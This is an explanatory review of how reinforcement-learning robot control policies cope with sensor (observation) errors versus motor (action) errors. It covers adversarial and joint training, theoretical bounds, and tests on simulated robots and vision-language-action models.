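Glossop and colleagues concluded that learned policies withstand action disturbances better than observation disturbances. The wave tests support this, but in the impulse test action disturbances did more harm. A likely reason is that the policy can respond to a false reading only with an action the motors can deliver. Suppose the hovering drone's motors can move it by at most 1 unit per step. A single reading wrong by 100 units then displaces it by at most 1 unit, while a single shove of 100 units displaces it by 100.

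Waves do more harm than white noise, probably because they keep the reading wrong in one direction for several steps, so the errors cancel less. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) found a similar contrast in a robot hand trained with random position errors of typically 1 centimetre. The hand kept more than 60% of its performance on both tasks when the random errors were tripled. When the researchers added a constant offset instead, larger offsets made the hand worse at assembling a syringe than a policy that sensed only the hand's joints.

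The 2022 ranking also comes from a single machine. The supplement tests a simulated quadrotor with a changed mass, action noise and outside forces, but its plots show no drone results under observation noise. In one test on the cart-pole with noise on both observations and actions, PPO's tracking error rose from 0.18 to 2.5, with a standard deviation of 6.0. A standard deviation more than twice the average suggests that a few runs failed badly and the rest were barely affected. In a separate test, action noise alone, with a standard deviation of 3 newtons, raised PPO's error only from 0.22 to 0.26. The joint test has no matching run with observation noise alone, so it cannot show whether the two errors interacted.

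### Learning with the errors present

Part of the tolerance for action errors may come from the learning method. PPO and SAC explore by choosing their actions partly at random, so a policy that trains "without disturbances" has still practised with inexact actions, but never with inexact observations. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) supports this explanation. Its policies learned to control a pendulum and a hopping robot without outside noise, and were rewarded to different degrees for acting randomly. When random errors were then added to their actions, the policies trained with more randomness avoided failure more often. They had learned to stay away from states where many actions lead to failure, and they earned less reward as a result.

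In a 2022 study, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with white noise at various levels. Returns dropped almost to zero as soon as the noise affected the observations. Action noise during training made little difference except at certain high levels.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found the same asymmetry on harder tasks. They trained SAC for a million steps on simulated walking and running robots. Mild observation noise badly impaired learning on a four-legged runner and a humanoid, while action noise had a noticeable effect only at higher levels. One theoretical reason is that a policy that uses only the latest noisy observation cannot determine the state or average the noise away. Action noise makes the robot respond less predictably, but the current state still contains all the information a policy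 needs to choose well.

Noise also disrupts learning, so lost information is only part of the explanation. Neural networks tend to overfit to their early experience and then lose the ability to learn from later data. Bordne and Biedenkapp countered this by reinitialising the networks every 200,000 steps. This improved final scores on the two harder tasks, and the improvement grew with observation noise but not with action noise. A low score after noisy training can therefore mean that the algorithm failed to learn a good policy for noisy readings, even though one exists.

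Training can still succeed when noise is smaller or less persistent. The robot hand above learned with 1-centimetre errors. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a part into an 8-millimetre hole whose reported position was typically off by 1 millimetre. Training was unreliable with 2.5-millimetre errors, and some runs produced overcautious policies that performed poorly. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), trained robots in a simulated maze with zones where the camera went black or the laser scanner returned heavy noise. This training improved navigation in such zones but usually made it somewhat worse in clean mazes. The robots still had accurate readings to learn from outside the zones, unlike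 the cart-pole agents, whose noise never stopped.

### Vision-guided drones

The more recent *Learning to Fly* (Jamwal and Chebrolu, 2026) compares two PPO policies with two classical, hand-designed controllers. In its simulation, a drone must keep a target in the centre of its camera image and at a set distance. Each policy receives the target's horizontal and vertical offset in the image, its relative depth, and nine measurements of the drone's own velocity, rotation and tilt. One of the policies trained on gradually harder target positions. Of the classical controllers, one only centres the target and the other also regulates distance.

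None of the controllers had been trained or tuned for errors. Jamwal and Chebrolu then applied three kinds of error at a nominal level of 0.2: random noise on the commands, random noise on the three visual values, and dropout, which gives the visual values a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

| Controller | Reward change, action noise | Reward change, visual noise | Reward change, dropout | Flights completed under visual noise |
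|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained directly | +2.1% | −27.1% | +1.8% | 97.3% |
| PPO, trained in stages | 0.0% | −25.4% | +0.4% | 97.2% |
| Classical, centring only | −9.1% | −36.6% | +0.5% | 86.7% |
| Classical, with distance | −6.2% | −39.1% | −0.2% | 85.1% |

Visual noise was the strongest perturbation for every controller, but the learned policies lost a smaller share of their reward than the classical controllers. However, the classical controllers started from higher scores. With a static target, they scored 99 and 102, compared with 87 and 89 for the learned policies. If the percentage losses apply to those scores, visual noise left all four controllers between about 62 and 65. The learned policies had a clearer advantage in the number of flights they completed.

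The shared noise level, a standard deviation of 0.2, is also relatively larger for image offsets than for commands. It is a fifth of the offsets' range (−0.5 to 0.5) but only a tenth of the commands' range (−1 to 1). It is also nearly nine times the directly trained policy's usual centring error of 0.023. In addition, the drone's inertia smooths out rapid errors in thrust and torque before they affect its motion.

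"Observation noise" here also means noise on only three of the twelve inputs. A policy trained without the nine measurements of the drone's own motion completed 4.4% of its flights, compared with 97.1% for the full version, so errors in those measurements might do far more harm than errors in the visual values. Other sensing errors had little effect. Changing the camera's focal length by 20%, which gives the offsets the wrong scale, altered the reward by at most 1.2%. A scale error is proportional to the offset, so it is small near the centre of the image. The chance of losing five readings in a row is about 1 in 3,000, so the dropout test produced mostly very short gaps and is weak evidence about a target that disappears for several seconds.

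### Action errors in policies learned from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns only from recorded data, without trying anything on the robot or in a simulator. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) compared three offline algorithms with three that learn by interaction (PPO, SAC and TD3). They multiplied the torque at each joint by a factor that stayed constant for a whole episode, an effect that a worn actuator might have. The factors changed the torque by up to 30% on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and by up to 50% on the four-legged Ant. The factors were either random or the most harmful that a search algorithm could find.

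The table gives the average reward of the three algorithms in each group. The last column, calculated from the averages, is the share of the error-free reward lost in the worst case.

| Robot | Learned from | No error | Random errors | Worst-case errors | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert recordings | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 85% |
| Hopper | Mediocre recordings | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 63% |
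| Hopper | Interaction | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | Expert recordings | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | Mediocre recordings | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 41% |
| HalfCheetah | Interaction | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 42% |
| Ant | Expert recordings | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | 129% |
| Ant | Mediocre recordings | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 57% |
| Ant | Interaction | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 75% |

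Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable to action errors than policies that learn by interaction. Worst-case errors on HalfCheetah and Ant strongly support this for policies that learned from expert recordings, but the gap is small under random errors and absent on Hopper. On all three robots, policies that learned from mediocre recordings lost no larger a share of their reward than those that learned by interaction. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, since a mediocre robot's states and actions are more varied than an expert's. Speed may also matter, because the expert policies on HalfCheetah earn most of their reward by running fast, which may leave less room for error. In either case, the fragility depends on what the recordings contain, not on offline learning alone.

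A follow-up, *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), explains why expert recordings are poor preparation. Offline algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded actions because they cannot check their estimates for any others. However, a joint that delivers only 70% of its torque needs a command about 43% stronger than usual, and recordings of a healthy robot may contain no such command. The study removed this constraint from policies trained on expert recordings and let them practise in simulation for a million steps. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, Ant's score under worst-case errors rose from −21 to 33 with error-free practice, and to 92 when some practice episodes included worst-case errors. On Hopper, error-free practice raised the worst-case score only from 14 to 17.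 Practice with errors raised it to 84 but reduced the error-free score from 111 to 84.

Large pretrained robot models, which also learn largely from recordings, can be fragile to action errors (see *How do robots run by large pretrained models cope with both errors?*). Neither study by Ayabe and colleagues includes observation noise, so they show how much harm action errors can do, but not whether they do more harm than observation noise.

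### A metre against a newton

To rank the two errors, an experimenter must decide how much observation noise to compare with how much actuation disturbance. The two have no common unit, since a position error is in metres, for example, and a force is in newtons. Even the cart-pole's four observations are in different units, namely metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second.

A false reading acts only through the command, so an observation error e has the same effect as an action error of policy(x + e) − policy(x). For the hovering drone in the earlier example, that equivalent action error is −k times the reading error, where k is the gain. Which error does more harm therefore depends on the gain, even when both errors have the same size and unit. The disturbance did more harm than the noise at k = 0.618 and less at k = 1.5.

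Converting every observation error into its equivalent action error does not settle which does more harm, because the conversion depends on the policy under test. The same sensor fault would produce a larger action error for a policy that reacts strongly to its observations than for one that reacts weakly, so the comparison would hide the difference in sensitivity that the test should reveal.

Many studies set observation and action errors to the same percentage of their respective ranges. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) tested five algorithms on five simulated robots with errors of up to 200% of either the range or the current value. Observation errors did at least as much harm as action errors up to about 50%, beyond which action errors did more. On HalfCheetah, most of the harm from observation errors appeared within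 the first 10%, while action errors of up to 5% had little effect.

The crossover probably has the same cause as the harmless impulse on the cart-pole. The policy can only choose an action within its limits, however wrong the observation is, so the harm from observation error levels off. But an action error of 100% in the opposite direction cancels the command, and one of 200% reverses it. A study that tests only small errors could therefore rank the same policies in the opposite order from one that tests only large errors.

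The range is also partly arbitrary. A tenth of the range is 1 metre for a drone in a 10-metre room and 10 metres over a 100-metre field, even if the drone's task in both is to hover over a mark. If the range is much wider than the robot normally uses, an error set as a percentage of it will be unrealistically large.

A more practical scale, the *share of what occurs in service*, compares each error with its usual size on the working robot. Engineers need this comparison to decide whether to buy better sensors or better motors, but the result depends on the equipment and location as well as the policy. Moving a drone from a laboratory where its position is accurate to a millimetre to a field where it is accurate to a metre raises the noise variance a millionfold, even though the policy stays the same. Typical values are also a poor guide to rare faults, such as a satellite receiver that suddenly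 reports a position 50 metres away.

Figures for the size of errors in real use are also often assumptions. To represent real sensor noise, *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trains its drone with random position errors of 0.001 (a millimetre if the position is in metres). Motor errors are even harder to measure, because the controller has no record of the force the motors deliver.

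The third option is *equal loss of reward*. The experimenter increases each error until the score falls by, say, 10%, and reports both sizes. This avoids choosing a budget in advance, but the two thresholds are in different units, perhaps 5 newtons and 0.1 metres, so the original problem of comparing them remains. The thresholds also depend on the chosen loss, and the two damage curves may cross, as those of Liu and colleagues do. A percentage loss can also mislead when the starting scores differ. Under random errors on HalfCheetah, the policies learned from expert recordings lost 28% of their reward and those learned by interaction lost 17%, but the policies from expert recordings still earned more.

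Dividing each threshold by the error's usual size in service removes the units. If a policy loses a tenth of its reward at three times its usual sensor error, but only at eight times its usual motor error, sensor error is the greater threat. This ratio requires measured errors for both sensors and motors, and the researchers above chose their error sizes in other ways. Glossop and colleagues, for example, used ranges that ran from success to failure, and Ayabe and colleagues used torque errors large enough to cause a clear loss.

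For these reasons, the frequent finding that observation noise does more harm applies to particular policies under particular noise budgets. Bordne and Biedenkapp show the asymmetry clearly, but they warn that the sizes of their two noises are not directly comparable. In a trial on a real boat, actuation errors mattered most (see *What has happened on real vehicles?*). Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the ranking of learning methods also depends on which part of the loop the experimenter alters, and that no method was best throughout. They argue that a claim of robustness should state which part changed and how, because a method that handles one change may not handle another.

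## Does training against one error protect against the other?

Training against one error only partly protects a policy against the other. A policy that withstands wrong actions also withstands small false readings if its commands do not change sharply with its observations, but one that withstands false readings may have no tolerance for wrong actions. Erdem and Üre found in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that policies trained against a single error often failed in simulation when both errors occurred together.

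Most of this work uses adversarial training. A second neural network, the opponent, learns which errors within the perturbation budget reduce the policy's score the most, while the policy learns to score well despite them. Researchers built the method on two mathematical models, one for false observations and one for wrong actions, and each model assumes that the other kind of error does not occur.

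Both extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a learning problem. At each step the robot is in some state s and the policy picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The goal is to maximise the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. When nothing interferes, some optimal policy is *memoryless*, meaning it needs only the current state, and deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

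### An opponent that falsifies the observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the *state-adversarial* decision process, in which an opponent replaces the true state with a false one from a permitted set, such as all positions within a sensor's error limit. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the environment responds according to the true one. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

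For a fixed policy, a repeated calculation converges on the score under the worst possible opponent. Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that two familiar facts no longer hold. First, a policy that acts partly at random can beat every deterministic one. In the example, the opponent makes the policy that is best without errors misread every state and earn nothing, while a policy that picks its actions at random still earns some reward because false readings can't change its behaviour. Second, there may be no optimal memoryless policy, even among random ones. A policy that does better from one starting state may do worse from another, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

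Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage that the opponent can do to a given policy:

loss of total reward ≤ α·D, where α = 2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·(largest reward per step)

D measures how much a permitted false reading can change the policy's choice of action. It is the largest resulting change in the probability of any set of actions, so it lies between 0 and 1. The bound is very weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, α is about 19,800, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound rules out a total loss only if D is below about 0.005. It guarantees nothing for a deterministic policy if a false reading changes the action at all, because D is then 1.

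The bound is more useful for training, because it gives a reason to penalise the policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. For PPO, which draws its actions from a normal distribution, the penalty grows with the square of the change in the average action. In the hovering drone example, this penalty lowers the gain. Zhang and colleagues report that this penalty made policies much more robust to strong attacks on their observations. Simply mixing attacked observations into the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection.

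A penalty on sudden changes ignores later effects, whereas a clever opponent may choose an error that is harmless now but causes a fall later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains the opponent by reinforcement learning too, alternating between improving the policy and improving the opponent. The paper also warns against confusing this robustness with robustness to changes in the machine itself, which other papers call by the same name.

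### An opponent that alters the actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the policy observe the true state and gave the opponent influence over the action instead. They defined two versions, in which a is the policy's action, b is the opponent's, and α sets the opponent's strength:

- *Probabilistic*: the robot executes a with probability 1 − α, and b with probability α.
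- *Noisy*: the robot always executes the mixture (1 − α)·a + α·b.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight.

They proved that the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. The expected result of each step splits into a part that depends only on the policy's action a and a part that depends only on the opponent's action b, so the best action is the same whatever the opponent does in that step. The noisy version also has an optimal memoryless policy, but it may have to act at random. Their example is a robot with one state and actions from −1 to 1, whose reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.25, if the policy always chooses 1, the opponent chooses −1, the robot executes 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. If the policy tosses a coin between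 1 and −1, the opponent can't predict the result and does best by choosing 0, which gives a reward of 0.75², or about 0.56.

These proofs assume a finite number of states, and rewards and movements that vary smoothly with the action. They succeed where the state-adversarial model fails because both players know the true state, as in the standard theory of two-player games. A policy that receives false observations cannot tell some states apart and has to compromise between them.

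The evidence on action-robust training is mixed. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against both kinds of opponent, then tested them with changed masses and random actions. The resulting policies outscored ordinarily trained ones in most tasks, even with no disturbance, although the probabilistic version did worse at balancing an inverted pendulum. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much poorer results from the same idea on other tasks. The paper's own method replaces the trained opponent with a second estimate of future reward, which assumes the worst permitted action error at every later step. It then trains the policy to increase a weighted mix of the ordinary and worst-case estimates.

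The table gives their scores for policies based on TD3. The worst attack is the strongest of the four that they tried.

| Training | Ant, no error | Ant, worst attack | HalfCheetah, no error | HalfCheetah, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 | 719 | 9,745 | 2,941 |
| Random errors on the actions | 5,330 | 2,130 | 11,167 | 2,902 |
| Opponents of Tessler and colleagues | 705 | 56 | 1,461 | 676 |
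| Method of Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 2,853 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

The two studies may differ because training with an opponent is sensitive to its settings. Tessler and colleagues chose theirs on the one-legged Hopper and found that slight changes could radically alter the results of the noisy version of their method. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, Tessler's method lost only 9% of its ordinary score on Hopper but 85% on HalfCheetah. The newer method does better throughout, but the worst attack still removes between 54% and 75% of its score on the four robots tested. In the previous section's brief comparison, neither RARL nor RAP consistently beat plain PPO.

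Neither Tessler and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues falsified the observations of their action-robust policies. Part of the answer follows from a short calculation.

### A bound that works in one direction

Suppose a memoryless policy changes its action by at most L per unit change in its observation, where L is the policy's highest gain in the robot's operating region. Suppose also that the robot keeps doing its task under any action errors up to size r, however they vary from step to step.

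As the previous section showed, an observation error e has the same effect as an action error of policy(x + e) − policy(x). That difference is at most L·|e|, so if |e| is at most r/L, the equivalent action error is at most r, which the loop tolerates by assumption.

A loop that tolerates action errors up to r thus also tolerates observation errors up to r/L. If r = 0.2, the policy is guaranteed to tolerate observation errors up to 0.05 when L = 4 and up to 0.4 when L = 0.5. Two policies with the same tolerance for action errors can therefore differ eightfold in the observation errors they are guaranteed to tolerate.

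The same reasoning covers both errors at once. If d is the motors' own error, the loop is safe as long as

L·|e| + |d| ≤ r

so the two errors share one allowance. If the motors are already off by 0.1, half of the allowance of 0.2 remains for the sensors. The policy with L = 0.5 can then bear observation errors of 0.2, and the policy with L = 4 only 0.025.

The assumption about r is demanding because the action error that a false reading causes depends on the robot's state and on the shape of the policy. Passing a test with random or constant action errors therefore doesn't establish that the loop has the tolerance the bound requires. L is a maximum, so a neural network that reacts mildly almost everywhere but very sharply near one particular reading has a large L, and an opponent will look for that reading. A policy with memory needs a bound on how much its whole history of readings can change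 its action, because an old false reading may still affect its commands.

### Why the converse fails

The hovering drone example shows what the bound leaves out. Suppose the drone must stay within 1 metre of its target position and, as before, moves back by a fraction k of its measured displacement at each step. The table gives the largest errors it can withstand when an opponent chooses their direction.

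| k | Largest action error per step | Largest reading error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 m | 1 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1.5 | 0.5 m | 0.33 m |

The highest gain L of this policy is k, and dividing the middle column by k gives the last column exactly, so for this drone the bound has no slack. Training against the worst action errors would lead to k = 1, which also gives the best tolerance for false readings. But training against the worst false readings gives no reason to prefer k = 1 to k = 0.1, although the lower gain leaves only a tenth of the tolerance for action errors. A penalty on changes in the action, like the one that Zhang and colleagues add, would favour the lower gain. (Against random noise, as shown earlier, a lower gain does have a benefit.)

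The converse fails because a false reading can only make the policy issue a command it would have issued in a nearby state, while a motor error can produce other commands. To imitate a motor error of size d, an opponent needs a false reading that shifts the command by d, and if the policy reacts weakly, no permitted reading does so. A converse would need a minimum gain as well as a maximum. If every unit of observation error shifts a one-motor policy's command by at least m, then tolerance for observation errors up to ε implies tolerance for action errors up to m·ε. The drone at k = 0.1 has m = 0.1 and ε = 1 metre, which gives the 0.1 metres in the table. This rule fails when the command saturates, because saturation limits the effect of a false reading but not that of a faulty motor or a gust.

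### Two ways to withstand a false reading

Training can improve the guaranteed tolerance to observation errors, r/L, by lowering L, which makes the policy react less, or by raising r, which means choosing a way of doing the task that leaves more room for mistakes. Only a higher r also helps against action errors.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between two weaknesses. One is a policy that is not smooth, so a slight change in its input produces a very different action. The other is part of the task. In the paper's example, a valley has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Smoothing the policy will not teach a robot to make this detour, because the robot has to learn from the long-term consequences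 of its errors.

A wide bridge also leaves more room for error when a robot's wheels slip. Training a robot to leave itself more room could therefore protect it against both errors, although Nakanishi and colleagues apply their method only to false observations. Training that only smooths the policy gives no reason to expect this. A policy's score under observation attacks does not show whether it has learned to leave more room or only to respond more smoothly, which may be one reason cross-tests give uneven results.

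Learning long-term consequences takes many simulated steps, and training a policy and its opponent in turns takes about twice as many, because each has to gather new experience of the other. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra steps by working out the opponent's best choices from the policy's estimates of future reward.

### A game with both errors

Erdem and Üre combined the two models in a single game. The opponent knows the true state s and chooses p and q, which range from −1 to 1 for each observation and each action:

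- the policy receives s·(1 + κ·p)
- the robot executes a + η·q

Here κ sets the strength of the attack on observations, and η sets the strength of the attack on actions. Erdem and Üre write that their game still guarantees both players optimal memoryless strategies. This is doubtful, since they present the state-adversarial process as a special case of their game, and Zhang and colleagues proved that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist for that process. The experiments do not depend on this guarantee, because neural networks do not provide it anyway.

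The opponent cannot see the policy's internal workings and learns only from the policy's score, which it tries to lower. Erdem and Üre first tried a *naive* opponent that chooses all its errors at once, as one list. It concentrated on the observations. They then built a *balanced* opponent, whose network has one output for the observation errors and another for the action errors. The network chooses the observation errors first and passes them to the part that chooses the action errors. This matters because the false reading has already changed the command by the time the action error is added. The learning rule gives the two outputs equal weight.

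They tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there (PendulumSwingup), spinning a hinged object with a robot finger (FingerSpin), and running on two legs (CheetahRun). All the policies were trained with PPO and differed only in the errors applied during training. Observations and actions were scaled to between −1 and 1, and both κ and η were 0.05 in the first two tasks and 0.10 in CheetahRun. The scores below are averages under the balanced joint attack, each followed by its standard deviation over 20 episodes.

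| Trained against | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on both | 193 ± 386 | 15 ± 21 | 518 ± 137 |
| Action attacks | 793 ± 270 | 17 ± 16 | 880 ± 31 |
| Observation attacks | 441 ± 397 | 12 ± 12 | 720 ± 119 |
| Balanced joint attacks | 922 ± 61 | 798 ± 32 | 915 ± 3 |

With no attack, the policies in the last three rows all scored between 886 and 975, so the attack caused the low scores. The result is clearest on FingerSpin, where training against either error alone gave the policy almost no protection against both at once, while joint training preserved about 90% of its undisturbed score. On CheetahRun, by contrast, the action-trained policy did nearly as well as the jointly trained one.

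The naive joint attack reverses the order of the two single defences:

| Trained against | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on both | 734 ± 367 | 249 ± 15 | 731 ± 27 |
| Action attacks | 197 ± 394 | 31 ± 46 | 593 ± 294 |
| Observation attacks | 913 ± 66 | 486 ± 26 | 787 ± 75 |
| Naive joint attacks | 920 ± 59 | 877 ± 15 | 906 ± 2 |

Observation training beats action training on all three tasks against the naive opponent, because that opponent mostly falsifies the observations. Even training with random noise beats action training against this opponent, although it scored lowest on two of the three tasks against the balanced one. A study that tested only one of these opponents would therefore have recommended the wrong single defence against the other.

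Joint training also worked when only one error was present. Against attacks on the actions alone or the observations alone, the policy trained with the balanced opponent scored between 833 and 932. The one trained with the naive opponent scored between 679 and 921, with its lowest score on PendulumSwingup under observation attacks. Training against both errors therefore may not protect equally against each if the opponent neglects one of them. Without errors, joint training did not lower scores much except on FingerSpin, where the policy trained with the balanced opponent scored 886 and an ordinary policy scored 931.

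### How much weight the cross-tests can bear

The large standard deviations reflect a split between episodes that succeed and episodes that fail. On PendulumSwingup, four episodes scoring 984 and sixteen scoring zero would produce exactly the average of 197 and deviation of 394. By the same reasoning, the action-trained policy probably succeeded in about 18 of its 20 episodes under the balanced attack, and the observation-trained policy in about 11. The policy trained with random noise seems to have failed in about 4 of 20 episodes even with no attack, when it scored 760 ± 380. The average scores are therefore rough counts of successes, and a few lucky starts can change them substantially.

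The deviations also describe only one policy per method, because Erdem and Üre trained each method five times and tested the median policy. Another training run might have produced a policy with a different weakness, and the tables cannot show how often this would happen.

A more serious doubt is that the test used the same kind of opponents as joint training, so the jointly trained policies had already trained against this kind of attack and the others had not. Each jointly trained policy also faced only its own kind of joint opponent. These opponents appear to have fallen short of the worst case. A joint opponent can choose to attack only observations or only actions, so at the same strength it should do at least as much harm as an opponent limited to one of them. Yet on CheetahRun, the policy trained with the balanced opponent scored higher under the joint attack (915) than under action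 attacks (890) or observation attacks (868). In every task, the policy trained with the naive opponent did better under its joint attack than under observation attacks alone. A new opponent trained against each finished policy might produce much lower scores.

For the same reason, the scores are weak evidence of how the two errors interact. For the policy trained with the balanced opponent on FingerSpin, the action attack lowered the score by 10 points, the observation attack by 52 and the joint attack by 88, about 25 more than the two separate losses combined. On CheetahRun, each separate attack lowered the score but the joint attack did not. Different opponents produced these losses, so the differences reflect the opponents' skill as well as any interaction.

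Erdem and Üre also tested action-trained policies against observation attacks and observation-trained policies against action attacks. Scores fell in most cases, and they reasonably conclude that robustness to one error does not imply robustness to the other. But they report each change relative to a matched pair of policy and attack, not relative to an untrained policy under the same attack. The test therefore shows that a mismatched defence is usually worse than a matched one, and does not establish whether it is better than no defence.

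The strengths of the two attacks are not comparable either, as Erdem and Üre acknowledge. At a strength of 0.05, an observation attack changes a reading by up to 5% of its value, while an action attack shifts a command by up to 0.05, whatever the command's size. The observation attack leaves a reading of zero unchanged, so it cannot imitate a position sensor that is half a metre out when the drone is at its target and the correct reading is zero. The observation-trained policies were never exposed to a bias (a constant offset), so their results are little guide to how they would handle one. With other units or other forms of error, the ranking of action training and observation training could change again.

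The tasks are also small, and in all of them the policy starts from an almost complete description of the robot's state. A defence also failed to transfer in large pretrained robot models, which work from camera images (see *How do robots run by large pretrained models cope with both errors?*).

### Changes in the robot itself

Training against these errors can also give some protection against changes to the robot itself. Tessler and colleagues' action-trained policies coped better than ordinary ones with robots that were heavier or lighter than in training. Erdem and Üre scaled the mass and damping of their robots from a quarter to twice the normal value. The jointly trained policies coped with mild changes, but at the extremes their scores fell more sharply than those of policies trained against a single error.

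Some decline is expected, because a robot whose parts are all twice as heavy moves roughly as if its motors delivered half the commanded torque. At full command, that is an action error of 0.5, five to ten times the largest error in training. This does not explain why joint training did worse than single training. Erdem and Üre suggest that the jointly trained policies had specialised in resisting a stronger opponent, at the expense of adapting to a different machine. They propose combining adversarial training with domain randomisation.

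Domain randomisation needs no opponent. The simulator can draw properties such as mass, motor strength and sensor errors once at the start of each run, and the policy learns to maximise its average score over all the draws. The method handles both errors in the same run without extra computation. It can also include lasting faults, unlike the random-noise baselines, whose errors are redrawn at every step and average out. Training with random action errors tripled Ant's score under the worst attack in the experiments of Nie and colleagues, but it made no difference on HalfCheetah and lowered the worst-case score of a two-legged walker trained with PPO from 1,319 to 899.

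Domain randomisation is weak against rare combinations of errors because they have little effect on the average score, however much damage they do. The earlier loop with k = 1.2 becomes unstable when the motors and the sensor are both about 30% too strong. If a simulator draws each of these scale errors independently and uniformly between −30% and +30%, only about one run in 2,200 is unstable. In those runs the swings grow so slowly that they would barely affect the score of a short episode, so training would do almost nothing to lower the gain. An opponent free to set both errors would choose +30% for both, but this would prepare the policy only for that combination unless training also included the ordinary draws that the robot will meet far more often.

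## How do robots run by large pretrained models cope with both errors?

Large pretrained robot models often fail when their actions carry even a small lasting error. In simulation, training has recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to corrupted camera images, but only about a sixth of that lost to action errors. Most of the image corruptions were of kinds the model had seen in training. Few published tests apply both errors in the same run.

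### From camera images to a chunk of actions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate," and returns actions for a robot. Most start from a vision-language model, which has learned how pictures and text relate from large collections of both. Engineers then train the network to reproduce recorded demonstrations of robot tasks.

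*Rewiring Semantics, Dynamics, and Control* (Luo, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The model predicts a short sequence of actions (a *chunk*) from the latest images. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk and takes new images, and the model predicts again. Some models also receive the arm's own measurements of its joints and gripper (proprioception). The model doesn't correct the robot between predictions, so motor errors can add up over several steps and one bad image can spoil several actions.

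Many of the results below concern π0, which produces its chunks by *flow matching*. In training, the computer blends a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε, and the network v learns the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

- blend: x = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε, with τ between 0 and 1
- loss: |v(x, observation) − (A − ε)|²

At run time, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a chunk. OpenVLA, an older model, divides each action's range into intervals and picks one interval after another, much as a language model picks words.

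### Seventeen perturbations, one at a time

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. It applied 17 perturbations to actions, observations, the environment and instructions. The table gives π0's success rate under the action and observation errors. Commands run from −1 to 1 and pixel values from 0 to 255.

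| Group | Perturbation | Strength | Success of π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | – | 96.0% |
| Action | Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0% |
| Action | Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4% |
| Action | Sudden spikes | Size 1, with probability 5% | 51.7% |
| Action | Random flips to an extreme value | Probability 5% | 52.7% |
| Action | Uniform noise | At most 0.04 | 63.5% |
| Observation | Dead pixels | 10% of pixels | 20.8% |
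| Observation | Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 70 | 51.4% |
| Observation | Colour jitter | Up to 40% | 61.7% |
| Observation | Rotated image | Up to 20 degrees | 73.3% |
| Observation | Shifted image | Up to 15% of its size | 74.6% |
| Observation | Motion blur | Mild | 93.7% |

Success averaged 44.5% under action errors, 62.6% under observation errors, 80.9% with reworded or distracting instructions, and 74.8% under environmental changes. But the environmental average combines lighting changes and stray objects, which barely affected success, with an external force of 200 newtons, which reduced it to 37.1%.

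In a separate test, Guo and colleagues gradually increased the noise, measured as a share of each group's range. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% when the action noise reached 0.05 (2.5% of the range), and the model failed completely at 0.1 (5%). It tolerated much more noise on its inputs, relative to their range.

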